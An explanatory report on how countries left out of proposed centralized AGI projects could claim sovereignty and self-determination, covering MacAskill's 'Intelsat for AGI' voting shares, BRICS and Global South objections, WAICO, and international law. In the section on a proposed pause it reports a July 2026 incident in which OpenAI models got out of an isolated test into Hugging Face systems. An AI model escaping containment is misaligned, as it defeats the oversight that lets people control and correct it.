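# Sovereignty and Self-Determination Claims of Countries Excluded from a Centralized AGI Project

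## What is a centralized AGI project, and which countries would it leave out?

In a centralized AGI project, one state or a small group of states would hold a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. No such project exists, but since 2024 a commission of the US Congress and several researchers have proposed ways to centralize AGI development, usually with the United States in the lead. Some of these proposals would have every other country agree not to build its own AGI. The excluded countries' claims to sovereignty and self-determination arise because they would give up a technology that could remake their economies and defences, and would have little or no say over the states that kept it.

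Some people think a monopoly on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, is possible because training them takes so much computing power. This computing power, or "compute", comes from specialized chips and is counted in operations, or FLOP. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and thought another jump of that size possible by 2030. A training run that large would need a data centre with tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Few states could pay for that, and many of the steps in making the chips depend on just one to three companies each. Whoever controls those companies can, in principle, decide who trains a frontier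 model.

The case for centralizing is mostly a case about time. Companies and countries that race one another have a reason to skip safety work that might cost them the lead. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes this argument in a collection of essays, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A single project well ahead of everyone else could afford to stop for some months and test what it had built, and it would have fewer sites to guard against theft. The argument has opponents. In the same collection the political scientist Sarah Kreps holds that a faster and more open race might be safer than a long murky period in which no government knows what its rivals have. A monopoly also concentrates power, which even its advocates count as a serious cost. (Proposals to halt development everywhere start from the same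 fear of racing, but would bind the leading states as well as the rest.)

### Who would decide

The simplest design is a project run by the US government alone. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 *Recommendations* to Congress began by calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains". Congress would provide the money, and the executive branch would sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the commission had more or less left the mechanics to the executive branch. The plan aims for the US to reach AGI first. It gives foreign governments no role, but doesn't ask them to refrain from building AGI themselves.

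Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would pool money, chips and talent from the United States and other liberal democracies: Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European states such as the Netherlands or France. His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies pay part of the cost and receive technology and aircraft according to their tier. He doubts that the partners would have a vote. More probably, Washington would notify and consult them and then decide itself, and their influence would come from the terms they secured before joining and from the threat to leave. That threat has some force because the United States cannot easily do without the Dutch firm ASML and the Taiwanese firm TSMC in the chip supply chain.

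He compares the allied partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five, including legitimacy, and last on feasibility. All three candidates are Western projects, so the top mark for legitimacy means only that several democratic governments rank above one government or one company. The comparison doesn't show how the partnership would look from Jakarta or Lagos.

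A project under the United Nations would be the natural candidate by that measure, but it is the least developed of the designs. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses it briefly in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He grants that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China. But he thinks it would be less feasible, more generous to authoritarian governments and open to stalemate in the Security Council, and he drafts no rules for it. Because the Council's five permanent members hold vetoes, UN leadership would not by itself give countries such as Kenya or Peru an effective vote.

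### The "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill prefers a coalition modeled on Intelsat, the satellite-communications consortium that the United States and a group of partners founded in 1964. His proposal is the most concrete of the four designs and includes a draft treaty, so it is the easiest to test from an excluded country's point of view.

Forethought's plan has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" states, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip supply chain depends on them. The supply chain depends at least as much on Taiwan, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group because this might make China more willing to join as an ordinary member. Members agree not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the organisation's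 approval. Non-members that accept the same limit count as "in good standing" and receive certain benefits. Those that refuse lose all AI-related trade.

Votes are allocated by equity. The United States holds 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, and later members can buy 23% in stages. The remaining 10% is for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include which company gets the contract, what limits to set on the AI's values, when to release a model, which applicants to reject, and whether an outside state is in good standing.

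The founders' combined 67% exceeds the two-thirds threshold by a third of a percentage point. All other states and investors, voting together, would have 33% and could not block anything the founders agreed on. The smaller founders' stakes average almost 2%, so if one of them voted against the others, Washington would need votes from the later buyers. New Zealand could therefore be important in a close vote, while India could matter only if the founders disagreed.

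Companies may buy equity but may not vote it. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the organisation counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, and could pass major decisions by itself. MacAskill's main proposal guards against this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty at the end of the same note omits this condition. The draft is also unclear on whether the reserved 10% carries votes, because it ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. Even if the reserved 10% does carry votes, India, the most populous country in the world, would cast about 1% of all votes.

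A state that wanted more could buy a seat on the board of governors, which is open to any country with over 1% of the investment. At most 22 newcomers could join this way, if they divided the whole 23% among themselves. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1% of that is $10 billion, more than the annual budget of many governments.

The plan contains real checks on the United States, but only founders would hold them. Half of the computing capacity would sit in other founders' territory, the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut the data centres down, and no one could decrypt the finished model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill himself suspects that the United States would not accept the switches, according to a footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project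 to develop AGI*.

He calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but accepts it because he thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI. In his view, the project needs the United States, which would not settle for less influence. If he is right about American preferences, that explains the 52%. He gives different reasons for the other eight seats: small groups reach agreement faster, some of these states already trust one another with secrets, and the chip producers have what he calls hard power. The seats go to those who could obstruct the project. A country with no chip industry and no intelligence pact with Washington has nothing to bargain with, however large its population.

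MacAskill describes the note as work in progress on a line of research he does not plan to pursue. Since first writing it, he has become more doubtful of an international project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe. The draft treaty is interim and would be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. But if AGI is as consequential as he expects, the most important decisions would be made before then.

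### Who is left out, and of what

The nine founders make up less than 5% of the United Nations' 193 member states. They have about 765 million people, a little over 9% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion: 345 million in the United States, 123 million in Japan, 84 million in Germany, 70 million in Britain and 143 million in the other five. The United States, with about 4% of the world's population, decides all ordinary business. Every founder is a rich country, and none is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Belfield's list of likely partners differs slightly, with Taiwan and perhaps France on it, but it leaves out the same regions.

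"Left out" can mean several things, and much of the argument about fairness depends on which one a writer means. A state may have no effective vote on what the project builds and releases. It may be unable to develop its own frontier models because a treaty forbids it or no one will sell it the chips. It may lack access to the finished models, or have access only for as long as the supplier allows. That risk became real in June 2026, when foreign access to American models was cut off. A state may also get no share of the profits. The designs differ in how they combine these exclusions.

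| Design, and the state's place in it | Decisions | Development | Access to models | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-only project: all other states | No role | No ban, but a race they would probably lose | At Washington's discretion | None on offer |
| Allied partnership: the allies | Consultation, no vote | Through the joint project | Yes | By negotiation |
| Allied partnership: other states | No role | The newest chips may go only to the project | Left open | Left open |
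| Intelsat for AGI: non-member in good standing | Next to none | Only with permission above 10²⁷ FLOP | Restricted | A slice of the reserved 10% |
| Intelsat for AGI: state not in good standing | None | In defiance of the project, without AI-related trade | None | None |

In Belfield's partnership, allies pay for the project and use its models but have no more of a vote than Bolivia does. If an outside state is one without an effective vote, Britain and Japan would be outside states too. They would still be in a far stronger position than Bolivia, because they could withhold things the United States needs. Benefit sharing, the usual remedy, addresses exclusion from access and profits, but not from decisions or development.

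### Where things stand in late 2026

Private American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead the field, with Chinese competitors close behind. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said they had "near-frontier performance" but attributed much of their progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The committee is a partisan source with a reason to stress the threat, but such a narrow gap complicates any plan that relies on a comfortable American lead.

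The Genesis Mission is the US government programme that most invites comparison with the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research. President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs the mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). In July 2026, Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* put its size at $5 billion, half of one per cent of the $1 trillion MacAskill envisages for a single training run. By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects in fields such as fusion, enzyme design and particle accelerators, according to the department's *Energy Department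 Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department uses "Super Intelligence" as a label for the AI tools its scientists use, not for AI far beyond human ability. The executive order mentions other countries in a single line, about opportunities for scientific collaboration.

The US government has moved, somewhat reluctantly, towards supervising AI companies. On 29 September the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" along with an industry accord. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A presidential Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin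 and Ford, 2026), three bills before Congress would go further by letting a Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models.

For now, the heads of a few companies make most of the decisions about what to release. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares this concentration of responsibility to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Governments such as Brazil's and Kenya's already have no vote on those decisions, but no treaty forbids them to train a frontier model, alone or with their neighbours, if they can find the money and the chips. They would lose that option if they agreed not to train one.

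## What do governments and writers in the Global South object to?

Nobody has yet asked the governments of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) to promise not to build AGI. Most of their complaints about AI concern the systems people use today and the American companies that own them. The main exception comes from BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In July 2025 its leaders signed a *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in Rio de Janeiro, which includes a paragraph on AGI. They wrote that AGI could worsen inequality and "create new forms of technological dependence" if it were "concentrated in the hands of a few actors".

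That paragraph is the closest thing to an official objection to a centralized AGI project, but the leaders didn't say whether the "few actors" were companies or governments. They also didn't ask anyone to stop working on AGI, which they hoped would speed up growth in developing countries. Their guidelines apply only to civilian AI, so they wouldn't cover the military uses that a government would probably want from a project modelled on the atomic bomb programme. China, one of the signatories, has leading AI developers of its own and would gain from any campaign against American dominance.

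### No seat where the rules are made

The most widely supported complaint is about membership. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan belonged to all seven. Five of these countries would also be founders of MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". The figure of 118 is now two years old and would be lower if it included the agreements that governments have signed since. It also doesn't measure influence, since an initiative's larger members can ignore a country that has joined.

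The BRICS leaders wanted the UN to take the central role, and developing countries to have a "meaningful participation and role in decision-making" there. In their September 2026 declaration, they asked for more say in global decisions generally (El Ciudadano, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, 2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil said at the 2025 summit that the development of AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

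All of these are demands for a part in governing AI in general. A centralized AGI project would also decide what to build and who may use it. Governments that want a say over technical standards would presumably want one over AGI too, but this is an inference from what BRICS leaders have said. Aditya Vashistha, who leads Cornell University's Global AI Initiative, addresses AI development more directly. He writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built and tested, as well as in how it is governed. He is describing the current race between the United States and China, and a monopoly would presumably leave outsiders with even less say.

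### Dependence on other people's technology

In February 2026 Lula took his complaint to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he said, "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination" (Government of Brazil, *Mission to India*, 2026). He was talking about existing companies. Dias (2026) reports in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that Lula accused a handful of conglomerates of appropriating other countries' data without an equivalent return. A fairer price for the data might settle that complaint, but it wouldn't remove the danger of losing access altogether, which foreign users of American models experienced in June 2026.

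The BRICS leaders wanted countries to build their own AI rather than depend on others. They claimed that every country, whatever its stage of development, has a right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". Benefit sharing could let countries use AI and benefit from it, but it wouldn't let them develop it. The Intelsat plan would reduce this conflict by still letting a country train models with up to about 50 times the compute of GPT-4. But if AGI takes more compute than that, the ban would cover the technology that the leaders feared a few actors would keep for themselves.

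Some countries may not want to train such models. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that many panellists in New Delhi accepted that the scale of foundation models (the large general-purpose systems that other AI products are built on) was a barrier, and preferred to concentrate on specific national needs. For India, that could mean public services that work across 22 languages. Brookings was reporting agreement with its own recommendations, so it may have found more agreement than another observer would. A government with no plans to train a frontier model this decade may still refuse to promise never to train one.

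Rafael Grohmann, who studies digital labour in Latin America, doubts that governments are the right ones to make sovereignty claims. Interviewed for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), he traced the idea of digital sovereignty to anti-imperialist thought of the 1970s on how economic dependence shaped national development. He argues that governments have since revived the idea for their contest with big technology companies, and often avoid asking who holds power and who benefits. He prefers a "popular digital sovereignty" that puts control in the hands of communities. His doubt is serious if self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own development, because a government could win a seat on the board of an AGI project and still give its citizens no say in how it votes.

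### Safety as a reason to keep others behind

In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the Indian writer Mithun MK (2026) urged India to seek a temporary pause in frontier AI development, with independent evaluators inside AI companies and agreed capability levels that would trigger a halt. He wrote that India should also press for wider access, public-interest computing and local-language systems, because otherwise a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". Critics of the nuclear order express a similar fear when they speak of "nuclear apartheid".

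MK takes the danger seriously. He cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He writes about the frontier models of today and the near future, and would rather governments act on measured capabilities than argue over when AGI has arrived. He objects to a pause that protects the lead of American and Chinese companies. By his reasoning, a centralized project would be worse, because the leader would keep working while everyone else stopped.

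In 2025 the BRICS leaders raised a more commercial worry, that technical standards might become "barriers to market entry" for smaller companies and developing economies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the US delegation to New Delhi, has since made a similar argument. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that a focus on speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". He had come to promote American technology, and the argument served that purpose. But if he is right, it also counts against any American project that asked other countries to give up AGI for the sake of safety.

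### Development needs and rich countries' fears

A related complaint is about priorities. The BRICS leaders' September 2026 declaration called the right to development and digital sovereignty "central" to AI governance. It also mentioned AI's "immense opportunities" for growth, according to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026). BRICS Science Academies (2026) put climate change, public health, and food and water insecurity first, then complained that the AI that might help with these problems is "concentrated in a few countries and firms".

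These statements concern present-day AI, but their reasoning partly applies to AGI. If a project delayed the release of AGI by a year to test it, the delay would probably do the most harm where doctors and teachers are scarcest. None of the statements includes an estimate of that harm, or of how much risk would be worth taking to avoid it. MK thinks BRICS showed too little caution in a declaration that recognised AI's risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development.

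It is also doubtful that the fears belong only to rich countries. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that poorer countries have more to fear than most. Their paper, for the Canadian think tank CIGI, deals with AI that performs economically valuable tasks at or above the human level, which is close to AGI. (Their "Global South" leaves out China and Singapore.) They set out six risks:

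- **Lost income.** Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour. If AI did the work of call centres and, with robots, of factories, companies in rich countries could bring it home.
- **Worse wars.** Foreign powers already stand accused of supplying drones to the warring sides in Sudan, and could supply AI weapons in the same way.
- **Lasting dictatorship.** AI could make surveillance cheap and would be less likely than soldiers to disobey an order out of conscience. Courts and civil society are often too weak to resist.
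- **Manipulation.** People in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do.
- **Cultural subordination.** Developers train models largely on Western data and correct them with feedback that carries Western values.
- **Mass death.** An AI system might pursue goals that its developers never intended.

Some of this is conjecture. The section on manipulation, for instance, relies on studies of who believes misinformation, and their results may not apply to persuasion by AI. The argument about labour is stronger, because it depends only on AI becoming cheaper than the workers it replaces.

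A well-run monopoly might reduce several of these risks. It would have more time for tests and could refuse to sell weapons or surveillance tools to repressive governments. But it wouldn't bring back the lost jobs, and the cultural problem could get worse if one family of models dominated the world. Abungu and colleagues don't assess such a project. They advise governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that press the companies and Western states while the technology is still in development. Acting later may be too late, because users could get round a national ban with a virtual private network, and the data centres might be abroad. On this account, the Global South needs a say because it would bear the consequences and couldn't prevent them on its own.

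*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* makes another African argument, favouring competition over monopoly. The article comes from African Futures and Innovation, a programme of the South Africa-based Institute for Security Studies. It puts China about seven months behind the United States and welcomes the narrow gap, arguing that neither superpower would accept common rules unless the other had roughly equal strength. It adds that nuclear weapons "were used only when a single country possessed them". The argument extends beyond today's chatbots to AI systems that can improve themselves.

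Nuclear history supports the argument only modestly. The United States dropped two bombs at the end of a world war and none in the remaining four years of its monopoly. The rivalry that followed led to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The article treats the crisis as a success for deterrence, though others might attribute the outcome to luck.

African Futures and Innovation isn't asking for equal access either. It wants an end to open-weight frontier models, which anyone can download and run, because someone holds a "kill switch" for proprietary ones. But that switch threatens any country that depends on the model. The article welcomes parity between Washington and Beijing, which would still leave African governments relying on both to behave well.

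### Where to take the complaint

Governments argued for much of 2026 over which institution, if any, should deal with such matters. In New Delhi, Kratsios stated the American position, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI". He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and warned other countries against joining international efforts that sacrificed their "national self-determination". He also noted that President Trump had repealed an export rule that put partners such as India in "a supposed second tier".

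Kratsios offered other countries American technology. Under the American AI Exports Program, US companies would build data centres abroad ("They build it; it's yours"), and US agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay. Volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps would help put the systems to use. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's people. A country could have all that and still have no influence over the next frontier model. The BRICS leaders' idea of sovereignty also includes research capacity and technological autonomy of their own. Kratsios also encouraged other countries to let their "national champions" develop AI. The US would have to withdraw that encouragement, at least for AGI, if it led a project that required other countries to abstain.

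The summit's declaration was closer to the American position than to the Brazilian one. The participants agreed that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", according to Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, and that its principles include respect for national sovereignty. But Dias pointed out that it mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism, both of which Lula had come to defend. Lula reportedly hesitated before endorsing it.

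The UN went ahead with two bodies that the General Assembly had created in August 2025: an expert panel to assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue, where every member state can discuss it. During the New Delhi summit, Secretary-General António Guterres announced that the panel had been formed, according to an AFP report in TheNigeriaLawyer. Neither body can make binding rules. In November 2026 Guterres asked for something stronger, a global framework for managing AI risks backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Any such framework would need the cooperation of the United States, which Kratsios had ruled out in February.

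China, meanwhile, founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its aims are to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). But WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which lists Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. Guterres still attended, and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

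### Washington, Beijing or both

India and Brazil have similar complaints but have responded differently. India joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact of 12 countries to secure the AI supply chain, while Brazil took no part in the talks. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, a civil-society group, told Dias that India's policy on minerals, chips and data centres was "very much aligned" with what the United States wants. India has something to offer in that partnership and may expect better treatment as a supplier than as a critic.

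Brazil's independence has limits too. After his speech about domination, Lula met the head of Google, and he is trying to attract data centres to Brazil. Brazilian public bodies spent more than $200 million on Google products in about three and a half years, according to a 2025 study that Dias cites. Lula's attitude to China is also mixed. In 2025 he and the other BRICS leaders wrote that the world must avoid duplicate governance efforts "at all costs". In New Delhi he spoke of WAICO, the organisation China was planning, but said that no such forum could replace the universality of the UN, according to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*. Five months later Brazil became one of WAICO's founders.

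President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Xinhua and China Economic Review name ten founders, which have about 2.5 billion people in total, over half of them in China. That is more than three times the population of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan. But equality among the members depends on what the smaller ones can do when China disagrees with them, and neither Xinhua report mentions voting rules or any power over Chinese AI developers.

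China's material offer is modest so far. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, China Economic Review reported. Spread evenly over some 130 developing countries, that comes to about eight people per country per year. He has also proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and large language models, according to MK, which could be worth much more. A government that has downloaded an open model can keep running it on its own machines, whatever Beijing or Washington later decides. It would still depend on Chinese developers to keep publishing new versions.

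On this evidence, China looks more like a second patron than an equal partner, but a second patron is still useful to a government that has had only one. Brazil can buy from Google, join WAICO and campaign for the UN at the same time, and each supplier has some reason to offer better terms while the other is competing. WAICO's stated aims concern AI in general, and none of these arrangements is an agreement about AGI. If Washington and Beijing agreed to develop AGI together and keep it to themselves, Brazil and Indonesia would lose most of the bargaining power they get from the rivalry.

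## Does international law give outside states a claim?

A country with little bargaining power can still appeal to the law. No treaty deals with AGI, so its lawyers would have to rely on general rules about states, peoples and science, most of which governments agreed between 1945 and 1970. These rules support a government that refuses to promise not to build AGI. They give it much less protection from the consequences of refusing, and almost no right to the technology.

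### States and peoples

Politicians often conflate two principles in the United Nations Charter, sovereignty and self-determination. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", which are states. A state's sovereignty is its legal authority over its own territory and affairs. Article 1(2) refers to the "self-determination of peoples", which is a people's right to decide its political status and its own development.

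Sovereign equality doesn't entitle states to equal votes in every international organisation. In the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), member states agreed that they have equal rights and duties whatever their economic or political differences, and that each may choose its own political, social, economic and cultural systems. But the UN Charter gives permanent members of the Security Council a veto, and the International Monetary Fund gives its biggest contributors the most votes. An AGI organisation in which the United States held 52% of the votes would therefore be lawful if its members accepted those terms. Sovereign equality would help Kenya only if the organisation tried to give it orders without its consent.

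Self-determination appears again in two United Nations treaties from 1966, the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* and its counterpart on civil and political rights. Both begin with the same article, under which all peoples "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". A people excluded from a technology that was transforming every other economy might well argue that it could no longer pursue its development freely. But the General Assembly's declaration describes the right as freedom from "external interference", and a country that keeps an invention to itself isn't obviously interfering with anyone. States also have a duty to promote self-determination, though neither text specifies what a rich country would have to do or hand over.

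Grohmann also doubts whether a government is the right one to make such claims. *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* (Beverley and Limbaugh, 2025) defends sovereignty as a means to self-determination, but points out that a state can be sovereign even when its people can't determine anything. A dictator could demand AGI in his people's name and then use it to watch them. An elected government could, without asking voters, promise not to train its own frontier models. Under the law, the government in office can usually bind the state despite both problems. A government's claim to sovereignty therefore doesn't depend on how it treats its citizens, but its moral claim to speak for a self-determining people does.

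Much of the law on how far one state may pressure another comes from one case, the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It also mined Nicaragua's ports and cut aid to and trade with the country. The Reagan administration disputed the Court's jurisdiction and boycotted the hearings on the merits. Twelve of the fifteen judges nonetheless found that US support for the contras was unlawful intervention, according to the Court's summary of the judgment.

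The judges also gave the 1970 declaration some legal weight, although a General Assembly resolution is not a treaty. The United States had dismissed a 1965 declaration on intervention as "only a statement of political intention", but it made no such objection in 1970, when the Assembly called much the same rules "basic principles" of international law. The judges treated this as evidence that the United States accepted the ban on intervention as law.

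### Keeping the models

Suppose the project finishes a model and won't let other countries use it. The International Court of Justice has held that a state "is not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to. If the United States could stop buying Nicaraguan sugar, it can presumably decline to sell AGI. Aid has even less protection because it is voluntary, and the court thought that ending it could breach a treaty of friendship only in exceptional circumstances. The same would apply to a benefit-sharing scheme that rested on goodwill.

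An outside state would therefore need to find a specific obligation, and the best candidate is in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 15 recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" and commits the parties to conserve, develop and spread science. Article 2 requires each party to work towards the covenant's rights "through international assistance and co-operation", using as much of its available resources as it can.

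Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) build on these two articles in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, arguing that closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries is a legal duty of co-operation rather than charity. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights supports their premise in *General comment No. 25* (2020), which acknowledges the "unequal distribution" of the benefits and risks of science. They propose to judge arrangements by who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries gain capacity of their own. A centralized project might do well on benefits if it shared its profits generously, but it would do badly on voice, and abstention would rule out at least one kind of capacity.

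The legal argument is weak in several places. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has not ratified it, so Article 15 doesn't bind the country that would run the project. It does bind the other eight founders in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which have all ratified the covenant. Also, the right is to the benefits of science, and a country can benefit from a discovery without owning the laboratory. If AGI produced a malaria vaccine, Mozambique could combine Article 15 with the covenant's right to health to make a respectable case for the vaccine, but its case for the model that designed the vaccine would be much weaker.

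The wording is also weak on the points outside states would rely on. The parties to the covenant only "recognize the benefits" of scientific co-operation between countries. In the 1970 declaration, states "shall" co-operate to keep the peace but only "should" co-operate in science and technology. A project could also cite Article 15 of the covenant in its defence, because it protects authors' interests in their scientific work. It would have an even stronger argument if it withheld a model because the model was dangerous.

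Under present law, then, the project may withhold its models from outside states. A state that wants access should seek it by treaty, because the Court treated a treaty commitment as the exception to the freedom not to trade. Outside states with something to sell can use the same freedom. Under the covenants, peoples may "freely dispose of their natural wealth and resources", so a country that mined a metal the project's data centres needed could leave it in the ground, subject to any trade treaties of its own.

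### Abstain or lose the trade

Besides keeping the models, the Intelsat plan would end AI-related trade with any country that refused its compute limit. This raises the questions of whether the limit binds a country that refuses it and whether the project may punish that country for refusing.

If nine founders agreed by treaty to limit compute, the limit would not bind an outside country such as India. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside country without its consent, and Article 35 requires that country to accept any obligation in writing. The United States never ratified the convention but regards many of its provisions as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

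The International Court of Justice considered a related question when the United States objected to the size of Nicaragua's army. The judges held that no rules limit "the level of armaments of a sovereign State" except those the state has accepted, and that this is true "for all States without exception". It is debatable whether AGI counts as an armament, but if a country needs nobody's permission to build tanks, it is hard to see why it would need permission to train a general-purpose model.

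A state can give up this freedom by agreement. The judges found nothing to stop it from binding itself even on how it holds elections, since a state is sovereign "for the purpose of accepting a limitation of its sovereignty". A government that had signed a treaty of abstention couldn't later plead sovereignty against it. But the promise would have to be legally binding. When Nicaragua's revolutionary junta told the Organization of American States in 1979 that it planned free elections, the Court considered this a political pledge. Even if the pledge had been legally binding, the judges added, only the organisation that received it could have insisted on it, not the United States. By that reasoning, a mention of abstention in a summit declaration would probably bind nobody. If a state made its promise to an AGI organisation, Washington wouldn't be entitled to enforce it alone, although with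 52% of the votes it might not have to act alone.

A country could also lose the freedom more gradually. If nearly every state abstained, and did so in the belief that the law required it, abstention could become a customary rule. Custom generally doesn't bind a state that has objected openly from the start, so a government that wanted to keep the option would do well to say so early. (The Security Council has its own powers to impose obligations, which are a separate matter.)

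A government that agreed to abstain would have to justify this to its own scientists. Parties to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights promise to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research", and may limit it only by law and solely to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". A training limit would have a fair chance of passing that test if it kept the public safe, but not if it protected a foreign project's commercial lead.

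The project's threat is harder to judge. The International Court of Justice defined forbidden intervention as the use of coercion on a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Whether to develop AGI looks like such a matter. The UN General Assembly declaration seems to settle the question of coercion too, because it forbids states to use "economic, political or any other type of measures" to make another state subordinate its sovereign rights. On a plain reading, the declaration prohibits a threat to cut off trade unless a country gives up AGI.

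The judges in 1986 read the rule more narrowly. The United States had ended its aid to Nicaragua in 1981, later cut the country's sugar quota by 90%, and banned trade altogether in May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these measures were lawful in themselves but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The Court rejected this argument in one sentence, without giving reasons, saying it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the rule.

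That brevity leaves outside states room to argue that their case is different. The ruling covers the measures that Nicaragua complained of, which came from one country, and Nicaragua could look for other customers. If everyone who controlled the supply of advanced chips joined the project, a country that refused its terms might have no other supplier. The project would also openly ask states to give up a sovereign choice and would announce in advance the penalty for refusing. However, the Intelsat plan would stop only AI-related trade, which is less than a general embargo, and governments impose sanctions so often that few can believe the practice is illegal. A court would probably follow the 1986 ruling as long as a refusing country could still buy chips and models from China. It might hesitate if China had joined the project and AI had become as necessary to ordinary commerce as electricity.

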